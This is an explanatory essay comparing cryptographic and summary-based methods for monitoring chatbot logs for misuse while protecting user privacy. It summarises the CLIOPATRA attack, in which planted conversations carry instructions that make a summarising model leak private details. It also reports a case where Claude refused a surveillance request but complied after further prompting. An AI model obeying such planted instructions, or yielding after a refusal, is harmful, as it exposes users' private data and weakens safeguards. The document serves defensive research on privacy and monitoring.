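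OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign whose members seemed to be in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere. They wrote comments about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader. One user asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Another asked for a translation of instructions that appeared to be for the first user's colleague. The evidence also included an article that a Russian-speaking user had edited the day before publication. The campaign's fake commenters then cited the article against *Rolling Stone*.

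The table compares this campaign with three from Anthropic's report.

| Operation | What one conversation might show | What the conversations had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | A piece of flight-control software | Work on the same rockets and missiles, including questions within hours of a failed test |
| One operator in Bangladesh with 29 accounts | Some political news | A program that always requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts |
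| Alibaba, with more than 3,500 accounts | A programming task | A fixed instruction to write out the model's reasoning, for use in training Alibaba's own models |
| Commenters on the Argentine case | Comments on one news story | Shared instructions and articles |

A provider could still detect some of these links after encryption. Anthropic finds many groups of fraudulent accounts through technical data and irregular activity, which the provider could still see if it encrypted only the text. A key that tests for an exact match could find Alibaba's fixed instruction if the device had encrypted that instruction for matching. The Yemeni case is much harder because the engineers split their work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Someone would have to understand several sessions together to see it.

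The provider could run a single-input detector on each conversation and add up the scores for each account. This requires no new cryptography, but the provider then sees every individual score. To learn only the total, it needs a scheme that combines the conversations before revealing anything.

### Multi-input and multi-client schemes

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced multi-input functional encryption in 2014. In this scheme, a functional key computes *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ), where each *x* comes from a separate ciphertext. Each ciphertext belongs to a numbered position, and the key holder supplies one for every position.

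Suppose position 1 holds Monday's conversations and position 2 holds Tuesday's. The key returns the sum of two misuse scores. Alice scores 13 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, while Ben scores 4 and 9. The authority wants the provider to learn only that Alice's total is 15 and Ben's is 13.

The provider can also combine Alice's Monday with Ben's Tuesday, which gives 22. Subtracting Ben's total of 13 leaves 9, the difference between Alice's and Ben's Monday scores. The provider can also learn exact scores by opening its own account and writing a Monday conversation that it knows will score 0. Combining that conversation with Ben's Tuesday gives 9, which is Ben's exact Tuesday score. The provider can repeat this for every user, and then the multi-input scheme hides nothing that the single-input scheme revealed.

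The encryption's security definition permits this because it lets the key holder learn the result for every combination of ciphertexts, and a million users produce a trillion combinations of one Monday and one Tuesday. Functions that compare conversations can reveal even more. A key that returns the similarity of two embeddings, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, would help find accounts that use the same template. But if the provider encrypted the list (1, 0, 0, …) and compared it with Ben's embedding, it would get the first entry. With 384 such lists, it could recover the whole embedding. The provider must therefore be unable to encrypt lists of its choice, which is hard to guarantee on a service where anyone can open an account.

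In multi-client functional encryption, each client has its own secret encryption key and attaches a label to each ciphertext, and only ciphertexts with the same label can be combined. If Alice's device labels a week of ciphertexts "Alice, week 12", nobody can combine them with Ben's. The provider can learn Alice's weekly total without learning her daily scores. The usual schemes require a ciphertext for every position, so her device would have to encrypt a row of zeros for each day she didn't use the chatbot.

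Labels are much less useful for linking accounts, because someone has to choose them before encryption. Nobody but their owner knew in advance that the 29 accounts in Bangladesh belonged together, so they would not have had their own shared label. If all users shared one label per day, a suitable key could compare any two accounts, but users would lose the protection of restricted comparisons. Keeping that restriction prevents investigators from discovering connections they didn't expect.

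The practical schemes compute weighted sums. Abdalla and colleagues published efficient multi-input versions in 2017 and 2018, and Chotard and colleagues published a multi-client version in 2018 that needs no authority. A weighted sum can total the scores of separate conversations, but detecting a dangerous combination, such as a guidance program in one session and a warhead in another, requires a quadratic function. Agrawal, Goyal and Tomida showed in 2021 how to use pairings to compute quadratic functions on several inputs.

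Comparing conversations in pairs is slow. Ten million conversations form about 50 trillion pairs, and Ryffel and colleagues measured 2.97 seconds for one quadratic evaluation. At that speed, a single computer would take almost 5 million years to compare them all. Investigators would first have to narrow the search using account details.

A scheme for arbitrary functions of many inputs would be at least as hard to build as program obfuscation. To hide a program that takes 64 bits of input, someone could encrypt its code for one position, and both a 0 and a 1 for each of 64 others. They would then publish these 129 ciphertexts with a key that runs the code on one bit from each of the 64 positions. Anyone could run the program on any input by choosing the matching ciphertexts, but they couldn't read the code. This works because ciphertexts from different positions can be combined freely, which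 is the same property that harms privacy in a usage log.

### Searching old logs for a new threat

Investigators often start from a tip. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found an account that was producing political posts for Kenya in batches of exactly 50. Another tip, from the research project All Eyes On Wagner, led to someone in the Central African Republic who wrote for a radio station that the Wagner Group had founded. Most of the text looked like ordinary local journalism, so a detector would probably have found little wrong with it without the tip.

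Meta similarly gave OpenAI the lead to an account that wrote articles about African politics. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but investigators found no such person in the university library's records. A search can also grow as it proceeds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated posts and uncovered a fake think tank, copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

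With functional encryption, the authority would issue a new key for each search. The key would also work on old conversations, but the search could use only what the device originally encrypted.

If the device encrypted an embedding, investigators can ask about a new subject, such as Central African politics. They probably can't search for the name of the radio station, because the embedding of a long conversation may not preserve it. Encrypting the full text would avoid this problem, but no practical scheme would let investigators search it freely.

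The key also works on every user's logs. A detector for the radio station's favourite themes would flag its listeners, journalists who covered it and perhaps the researchers who sent the tip. The provider might promise to use the key only on certain accounts, but ordinary functional encryption wouldn't enforce that. Anthropic recently ran a narrower search of 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states. Most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science.

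Investigations also involve many small searches. A name leads to a website, which leads to a second account and a phrase that both accounts use. If each step needs a new key and an independent authority takes a day to approve each key, 20 steps take 20 days. In one of the data thefts that Anthropic describes, intruders went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An authority could approve keys faster or allow a broad range of searches in advance, but it would have less control over what the provider learns.

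### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider checks 10 million conversations, 100 of which are harmful, using a detector that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Correct flags: 95% of 100, or 95.
- False flags: 0.1% of 9,999,900, or about 10,000.
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 out of 10,095, or 0.94%.

This detector classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong, as with the earlier detector for planned violence. For half its flags to be correct, it could make only about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless conversations.

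The assumed error rates are fairly optimistic. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 gives a false-alarm rate of 4% on its own English test set. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested classifiers that protect Claude against questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers stopped more than 95% of a set of artificial attacks and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The table applies these rates to the hypothetical 10 million conversations and keeps the catch rate at 95%.

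| Source of the false-alarm rate | Rate | False flags | Correct flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 400,000 | 0.02% |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| Hypothetical detector | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.94% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. A test set contains many borderline texts, so Llama Guard 3 would probably make fewer mistakes on everyday conversations. Some refusals of ordinary traffic may also have been justified. The catch rates are even less certain, because testers can count only attacks that somebody has thought of. No practical functional encryption scheme could run these classifiers, and a weighted sum would almost certainly make more errors.

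The provider could reduce false flags by using more computing to run a second detector on the 10,095 flagged conversations. If this one also caught 95% of misuse and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. This estimate assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a thriller about a poisoning may well fool both.

### Reading a conversation after a flag

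A provider that banned everyone its detector flagged would ban about 100 innocent people for each guilty one, so someone usually reads the text first. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the usual process, in which investigators review activity first identified by tools, staff, partners or public sources to find out what the person was doing and how. In the hypothetical example, checking the flags would take about 840 hours at five minutes per conversation.

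The text also contains evidence that a score can't provide. The operator in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which leaves little doubt about intent. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location, then named their own institutions to Claude. OpenAI found scam workers in Cambodia partly because one asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

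Investigators can also compare the text with evidence outside the logs. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report named a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on several websites beside memes attacking Takaichi. A flag on the first conversation would have shown that someone had made a forbidden request, but not that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

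Cryptographers can turn the practice of reading after a flag into a mathematical rule. They can do it with predicate encryption, in which a key opens a message only if the message's hidden label meets a condition. Boneh and colleagues call this label an index, *ind*. For a message *m* and a key *k* with condition *P*, decryption gives

*F*(*k*, (*ind*, *m*)) = *m* if *P*(*k*, *ind*) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise.

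The symbol ⊥ means "no result". For a usage log, the index could contain the features a detector examines, and the message could be the whole conversation. Such a key is stricter than a company rule that reviewers may open only flagged conversations, because a reviewer with only this key can't open the others.

In the practical schemes, a key opens a conversation if values match exactly or a weighted sum is zero, but a detector usually checks whether a score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the key should open conversations that score from 11 to 20 on the earlier score for three counts, 2*a* − *b* + 4*c*. It could test whether (score − 11)(score − 12)…(score − 20) is zero. This expression has up to 286 terms when multiplied out, and the device must encrypt a value for each. The same test on an embedding of 384 numbers would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ terms. A general misuse detector therefore needs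 a more powerful scheme.

If the provider itself encrypts the log after answering the user, it can first run any detector and put the verdict in the index, so the threshold is no obstacle. But it can't apply an improved detector to old conversations this way, because their indexes contain only the old verdicts.

### What false alarms cost in privacy

In the hypothetical example, predicate encryption would keep 99.9% of the conversations sealed, but it would open about 10,000 that had nothing to do with misuse and leave five harmful ones sealed. If 10 million conversations arrived every day, reviewers could read about 3.7 million harmless ones in a year.

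Small error rates add up for a single user. Someone who has one harmless conversation a day would have about a 31% chance of a false alarm within a year, if alarms were independent. With 20 such detectors, the chance would exceed 99.9%. In reality, the alarms would fall mostly on people whose work or interests resemble misuse, such as nurses, novelists, security researchers and virologists. One alarm might also expose much unrelated material, since a person can ask about a computer virus and a divorce in the same conversation.

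Reading a conversation doesn't always reveal whether the user intended harm. After investigating the five biological cases in its report, Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names and institutions because identifying them could put them in danger. A detector that released such conversations more widely could do considerable damage even if every flag were technically correct.

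A provcould release less at first by using a key that returns only a flag, and a person at the key authority could then decide whether to open the conversation. Identity-based encryption, the simplest type of predicate encryption, would allow this if the device encrypts the text under the name of the account or conversation. The authority would issue a key for that name alone. A key for one conversation reveals little context, while a key for the whole account also opens years of private messages and any later ones under the same name. With 10,000 flags, the authority would need many reviewers of its own, who would have to decide before seeing the text.

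Predicate encryption also doesn't record who reads which conversations. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, but someone with a copy of a functional key can decrypt matching conversations on a private computer. A provider would still need protected machines and access logs to detect such abuse.

### Explanations, appeals and retraining

If nobody may read flagged conversations, the provider has to act on the flag alone. It could slow the account down, ask for proof of identity or warn the user. Those are reasonable responses to weak evidence, and a false alarm would do limited harm. A ban or a report to the police needs more evidence, because a person who loses an account deserves to know what they did wrong. If the flag comes from a weighted sum, the provider could accurately tell the user "Your score was 13", but that wouldn't explain which sentence caused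 the problem or whether the rule was fair.

The user can offer the missing text. If their device has kept the conversation and the random numbers it used for encryption, the user can provide both. The provider encrypts the conversation again with the same numbers and checks that the result matches the ciphertext in the log. A match proves that the user hasn't since substituted a more innocent version. However, this method forces an innocent person to give up their privacy to recover an account, and it fails if they have lost the device. The text also doesn't explain the detector's decision, although a reviewer could use it to make an independent one.

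Other companies also need evidence. De Mello Barreto points out that people banned from one AI service can move to another, and suggests central reporting to warn other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI already exchange such warnings, and Anthropic's report lists websites, hashtags and software names that others can look for. A provider that had only a flag could share account details but not phrases, plans or targets.

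Examples for retraining may be the hardest loss to replace. Anthropic feeds what it learns from each investigation, including new tactics, into its detection systems. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and the company used the finding to improve its safeguards and model training. If it had received only a flag, it might have known that something was wrong but not how the user got past the refusal.

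The provider would also struggle to measure its mistakes. To identify the 95 correct flags out of 10,095, it would have to read them or find outside evidence. It would need to read at least a sample to learn that most flags are wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about two correct flags, which is enough to show this but too few to judge the detector precisely. Users adapt to detectors, so accuracy figures become less reliable over time.

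Much of the training can use text from outside the logs. The 2022 survey *SoK* describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer trains a model on readable data and then applies it to encrypted data. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers largely on artificial conversations that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Paid testers and users who agree to share their chats can supply more. These sources would probably be enough to train a first detector and keep it up to date on familiar kinds of misuse. They would help least with schemes nobody had imagined, such as a dating app that hid its deception from app-store reviewers, because the provider wouldn't know what examples to write.

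## Other ways to search conversations without reading them

At least one research team considered using functional encryption to search private conversations but chose another method. *Synopsis* (Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for journalists who follow political messages and false rumours on WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so the company can't supply them. Instead, volunteers donate messages from some of their groups. The other members of those groups have not agreed to this, and some messages could put their senders in legal danger. The team therefore wanted journalists to learn how many messages resembled a given text without anyone, including the organisation that stores the messages, being able to read them.

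### Why Synopsis doesn't use functional encryption

With functional encryption, the volunteer's phone would encrypt each message's embedding, and the journalist would get a key for one query. The journalist would use the key to compute the inner product of each message's embedding and the query's, which is high when the two texts have similar meanings.

Xiao and colleagues rejected this design for three reasons. First, it would reveal too much. The journalists needed only a count, but a key works on one message at a time and would show which messages matched. Second, someone would have to hold the master secret key, and the volunteers would have to trust that person not to collude with the servers. Third, secure multi-party computation (MPC) also depends on parties that don't collude, so functional encryption seemed to them a less efficient way of doing the same thing.

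The remaining reason was speed. The table gives their figures for comparing a query with one embedding of 512 numbers. The last column gives the time to search 34,024 messages, their largest test. The MPC search time was measured, and the others are calculated from the time for one comparison.

| Method | One embedding | 34,024 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Functional encryption, on a CPU | About 10 seconds | About 4 days |
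| Functional encryption, on a GPU | About 0.5 seconds | Nearly 5 hours |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | About 650 milliseconds | About 6 hours |
| MPC | Just under 1 millisecond | About 30 seconds |

Xiao and colleagues ran the homomorphic and MPC versions, but they estimated the figures for functional encryption by multiplying another scheme's published time for one element by the length of the embedding. This estimate may be too high. Abdalla and colleagues' scheme for weighted sums should decrypt a list of 1,000 numbers in a fraction of a second. But even at a tenth of a second per message, the search would take almost an hour.

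Some of these objections matter less for misuse monitoring. A provider looking for a fraudster wants to know which conversation matched. It can also score each conversation once, when it arrives, while a journalist has to wait for an answer from the whole archive. But the objection to the master secret key applies just as much to a chatbot provider.

### How Synopsis counts messages

1. The volunteer's software turns each message into an embedding and shortens it to a few hundred numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between messages.
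2. It splits the embedding into shares, one for each server. It also makes a second copy of the embedding, adds noise to it, and splits that copy in the same way.
3. A journalist writes a query, chooses the days to search, and sets how similar a message must be to count as a match. The servers can see the query.
4. The servers jointly calculate the distance between the query and every message from those days, and count the matches for each day.
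5. They send their shares of the result to the journalist, whose computer combines them.

The messages stay secret as long as at least one server follows the protocol. In practice, one organisation runs all the servers and writes the software. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the servers could together change the code to access future messages. To give users much protection from itself, a chatbot provider would need at least one server outside its control.

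Synopsis offers four types of query. "Fine" queries use the exact embeddings and "coarse" queries use the noisy copies.

| Query | Journalist learns | Privacy budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Fine count | The number of matches each day, with noise added | Some for every query |
| Fine threshold | Whether the number exceeds a limit | Some, but only if the answer is yes |
| Coarse count | A less accurate number, often too high | None after a one-time charge |
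| Coarse threshold | Whether the less accurate number exceeds a limit | None after a one-time charge |

Each day's data has a fixed privacy budget because noise averages out over repeated queries. If 12 messages matched and a journalist could ask the same question a thousand times with fresh noise each time, the answers would average very close to 12. Once fine queries have used up the budget, the servers delete that day's exact embeddings and keep only the noisy copies. Journalists can search those as often as they like, because the volunteer's software added the noise before anyone asked a question.

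The amount of noise depends on ε, the parameter of differential privacy. The noise added to a fine count has an average size of 1/ε, so with ε = 0.2 the count should be off by about 5 messages. Xiao and colleagues measured an average error of 4.4, which fell to 0.5 with ε = 2. The coarse counts were much less accurate, with an average error of about 39 messages at ε = 1 for a test query that had only 75 true matches. They became useful only at ε = 3 or 4, where the error was two or three messages.

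The 34,024 test messages were in Hindi and came from 12 public groups that discussed Indian politics between June 2023 and November 2024. Xiao and colleagues report that fine queries were more than 94% accurate on their benchmark tasks, though they tested accuracy mainly on 3,442 messages from 26 days. In that set, the fine threshold query identified all three days that exceeded the limit and raised no false alarms on the other 23. The coarse version with ε = 1 raised seven false alarms.

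They also followed discussion of the Ram Temple in Ayodhya, a frequent subject of political argument in India. Coarse counts showed peaks in the middle and at the end of January 2024. Using fine counts, they then identified 22 January, the day of the temple's inauguration.

A chatbot provider could use the same method to learn that questions about ransomware had tripled in a week, but not who had asked them. The method returns one number for a whole day, with noise that hides whether any particular message contributed to it. With ε = 1, no answer is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given message in the database as without it. This protects someone who asks how to poison a relative as much as someone who asks about an illness.

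The guarantee covers single messages, so it is weaker for people who send hundreds of similar ones. Xiao and colleagues accepted this because such people are often the subject of the journalists' investigations. A spammer's messages might therefore appear as a peak in the counts, but the provider would not learn the account's name.

A provider using MPC could still identify accounts, because the servers could run a detector on each conversation and release a flag for each account. The detector could also be better than a weighted sum. At the speed Ma and colleagues measured for BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, checking a billion 128-token texts a day would occupy about 12,700 pairs of servers and require nearly 14 exabytes of one-time keys. This would be very expensive, but a provider could afford to check a small sample.

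Xiao and colleagues warn against simply copying their design for other purposes. WhatsApp is not involved in Synopsis, and they say a messaging company that ran such a system would have different incentives, including making money from it.

### Clio and its summaries

Anthropic searches for patterns without this cryptography. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes software in which language models read the conversations and people normally see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. The provider's systems still process the readable text, so Clio protects users from curious staff but not from an intruder who gains access to the original log.

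1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
2. An embedding model converts the answers into lists of numbers, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups the similar ones.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without personal details.
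5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing to narrow ones such as writing a dark comedy.

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio could identify the subjects of 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated in 15 languages. It put 94% in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. For artificial conversations about harmful subjects, it was right 84% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the test data, because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic harmful examples.

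Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes involved long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. This helps with misuse detection.

To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 5,000 conversations at different stages of processing. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the model found no such information in the final descriptions. The same model was 98% accurate on a separate test set with invented private details.

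Clio is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. At that price, summarising a billion conversations a day would cost almost $500,000 a day, but a sample is usually enough to find common patterns.

### Turning off the protections to find abuse

According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, employees have no access to raw conversations when they use Clio to study general patterns. For safety investigations, Clio keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check, and allows a few authorised employees to trace results back to accounts. Without these changes, Anthropic could learn from Clio that a spam network existed but not which accounts to ban.

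In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another group of accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also found people reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their text enough to escape exact matching, but Clio grouped their conversations because the meanings were similar.

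Functional encryption is worst at discovering such links. Clio can compare all the conversations because its models have already processed their text. In every case Tamkin and colleagues describe, authorised staff reviewed the suspicious group before taking action. These staff could read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups.

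Clio also helps Anthropic find errors in its misuse detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, then looked for groups where the ratings differed from the detectors' results. The detectors had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

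Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A single conversation about how to poison a relative may be grouped with many others about household chemicals. Anthropic therefore also needs detectors that examine individual conversations.

### Attacks on published summaries

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and given outsiders some access to its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations, but the researchers received only descriptions and totals. Anthropic staff first checked the descriptions and redacted or removed the under 5% that revealed how users had got around the company's safeguards. When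 such a study reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its safety team.

Anthropic also asked a laboratory at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published results, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The testers had two weeks and failed to identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive phrases.

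*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied a more active attacker, who knows a few facts about the target and plants conversations that Clio is likely to group with the target's. The planted text also contains instructions meant to make the summarising model repeat private details. The researchers tested this attack on their own copy of Clio, using 100 artificial medical conversations as targets and a public collection of real chats as background.

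Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack on a copy of Clio. When the copy used Claude models and analysed 1,000 background chats, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could infer the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing without Clio's output. A more cautious attack answered only when it found a clear match, and with Claude models it was always right. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it still identified the disease for 2% of targets without a mistake. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but the researchers tested such checks separately and found that they missed major leaks.

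Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so the attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations. The random sample, drawn from a very large number of conversations, would also have to include enough of the planted ones, and the resulting description would have to get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a dishonest researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could know the study's details in advance, and that malicious actors already send huge numbers of automated conversations.

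Random sampling protects any particular victim quite well, because an attack can work only if the victim's own conversation is in the sample. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, an attack on a given conversation would fail 99.9% of the time, however many others the attacker planted. This protection would weaken if Anthropic took larger samples or ran many studies.

### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

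*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google Research, replaces Clio's judgments about privacy with differential privacy. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio.

1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into numbers.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the centre of each group. The software then assigns every conversation to the nearest centre.
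3. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips the groups that appear too small.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals.
5. Another model writes a description from the most common keywords alone.

The model that writes the description doesn't receive any conversations. Even if it repeated its entire input, it would reveal only keywords that Urania had already made safe to publish. An attacker can still plant conversations, but the noise limits how much any other person's conversation can affect the result.

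Liu and colleagues proved that the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the ε values for choosing the groups, counting the keywords and estimating the group sizes, apart from a small allowance, δ, for cases where the limit fails. In their strictest test, these values were 2, 1 and 1, and choosing the list of keywords added another 1, for a total of 5. With ε = 5, a result can be about 148 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. This is a fairly weak guarantee, although they call the setting "high privacy".

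Even this guarantee removed most of the useful information. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics its results shared with those of a simplified version of Clio.

| Setting | ε for groups | ε for keywords | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
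| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 with very low privacy to 300 with high privacy. The remaining descriptions were not noticeably worse. A language model chose Urania's descriptions over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of cases, though it rated both poorly when it scored them separately.

Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared. Rare topics were probably the most likely to, because Urania skips small groups and noise affects small totals most. This is a serious problem for misuse detection, because if 10 million conversations include 100 harmful ones on various subjects, few of those subjects are likely to appear in the results. Urania is better suited to detecting increases in common kinds of misuse.

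The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so it gives less protection to someone with hundreds of conversations. It applies only to the published descriptions, and Liu and colleagues say it does not address the risks of collecting the conversations in one place.

Google already uses Urania to analyse users' prompts, as reported in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), its study of how people generate and edit images. Other researchers are trying to improve on Urania. *SHIP* (2026) compares it with four other methods that give strict differential privacy. But no method of this kind can tell a provider which account to ban while keeping its guarantee for each conversation.

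### Running the detector inside an enclave

A provider can also run the detector inside a secure enclave so that its staff can't read the conversations. The detector can be a large language model, and it can compare several conversations before releasing a verdict and the account name.

In 2017, Fisch, Vinayagamurthy and colleagues built Iron, a functional encryption system that used SGX, Intel's enclave technology.

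1. The key authority's enclave creates an ordinary pair of encryption keys. Users' devices encrypt conversations with the public key.
2. To approve a detector, the authority signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the detector's program. This signature serves as the functional key.
3. The provider starts a decryption enclave on its own computer. The enclave proves which program it is running, and the authority's enclave sends it the private key over an encrypted connection.
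4. The provider loads the detector into another enclave. The decryption enclave checks the signature and, if it is valid, passes on the private key.
5. The detector decrypts a conversation and releases only the result.

As with mathematical functional encryption, the authority never needs to see a conversation, and a new detector works on old logs. But the detector can be any program the hardware can run, so it can have many layers and apply a threshold at the end. The provider would then get a flag without the underlying score.

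Iron was faster than the best cryptographic schemes of its time, even for simple functions. The processor works on decrypted numbers, so running a complicated detector takes little more computation than it would without encryption. Intel's enclaves had only about 90 megabytes of usable protected memory in 2017, far too little for a modern language model. Newer hardware has removed this limit.

Mathematical schemes depend on the difficulty of a problem such as learning with errors, which any researcher can study. Iron's security proof instead assumes that the chip keeps programs isolated and that only a genuine chip can sign a report about what it is running. Users have to trust the manufacturer's design, which most of them cannot inspect.

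Researchers have broken this assumption several times. In 2018, a team used a flaw in Intel's processors to extract secrets from SGX enclaves, including keys for signing reports, and Intel had to issue updates. The cheap physical attacks of 2025 affected newer enclaves too, and some also recovered signing keys. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary program look like a genuine enclave. In Iron, that program could obtain the private key and decrypt the whole log.

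Chip makers generally don't promise protection against people who can tamper with the hardware, so enclaves protect conversations much better against a remote intruder or a curious employee than against the provider that owns the machines. Putting the machines in another company's building would help, as long as the two companies did not collude.

Iron's decryption enclave must also keep the private key for as long as the provider wants to run detectors, so a later break-in could expose old conversations. An enclave that only encrypts the log with a mathematical scheme would avoid this risk.

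### How the methods compare

The table is for a provider that wants to search a stored log for misuse. It leaves out the user and the chatbot, which have to read the conversation anyway. The performance figures come from different tests on different computers, so they give only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Who sees the text | Who must be trusted | Possible detectors | Can it identify one account? | Cost |
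|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional encryption | Nobody, unless the keys reveal too much | The key authority | Weighted sums and products of two numbers | Yes | From a fraction of a second to about 10 seconds for each embedding and detector |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Nobody, unless the key holder decrypts it | The holder of the decryption key | Any in principle, but only small models in practice | Yes, if the key holder decrypts the verdict | About 650 milliseconds to compare one embedding with a query |
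| MPC | Nobody, unless the servers collude | At least one of the servers | Any in principle; small language models in practice | Yes, but not if it releases only noisy counts, as Synopsis does | Under 1 millisecond to compare one embedding; about 1 second to run BERT on a short text |
| Secure enclaves | The program inside the enclave | The chip maker, whoever approves the software, and whoever can touch the machine | Almost any, including large language models | Yes, if the account's name leaves with the verdict | Slightly more than running the detector normally |
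| Automated summaries | The provider's models, and authorised staff in safety investigations | The provider | Large language models that find patterns across many conversations | Yes in Clio's safety investigations; no with differential privacy | About $0.0005 per conversation for Clio in 2024 |
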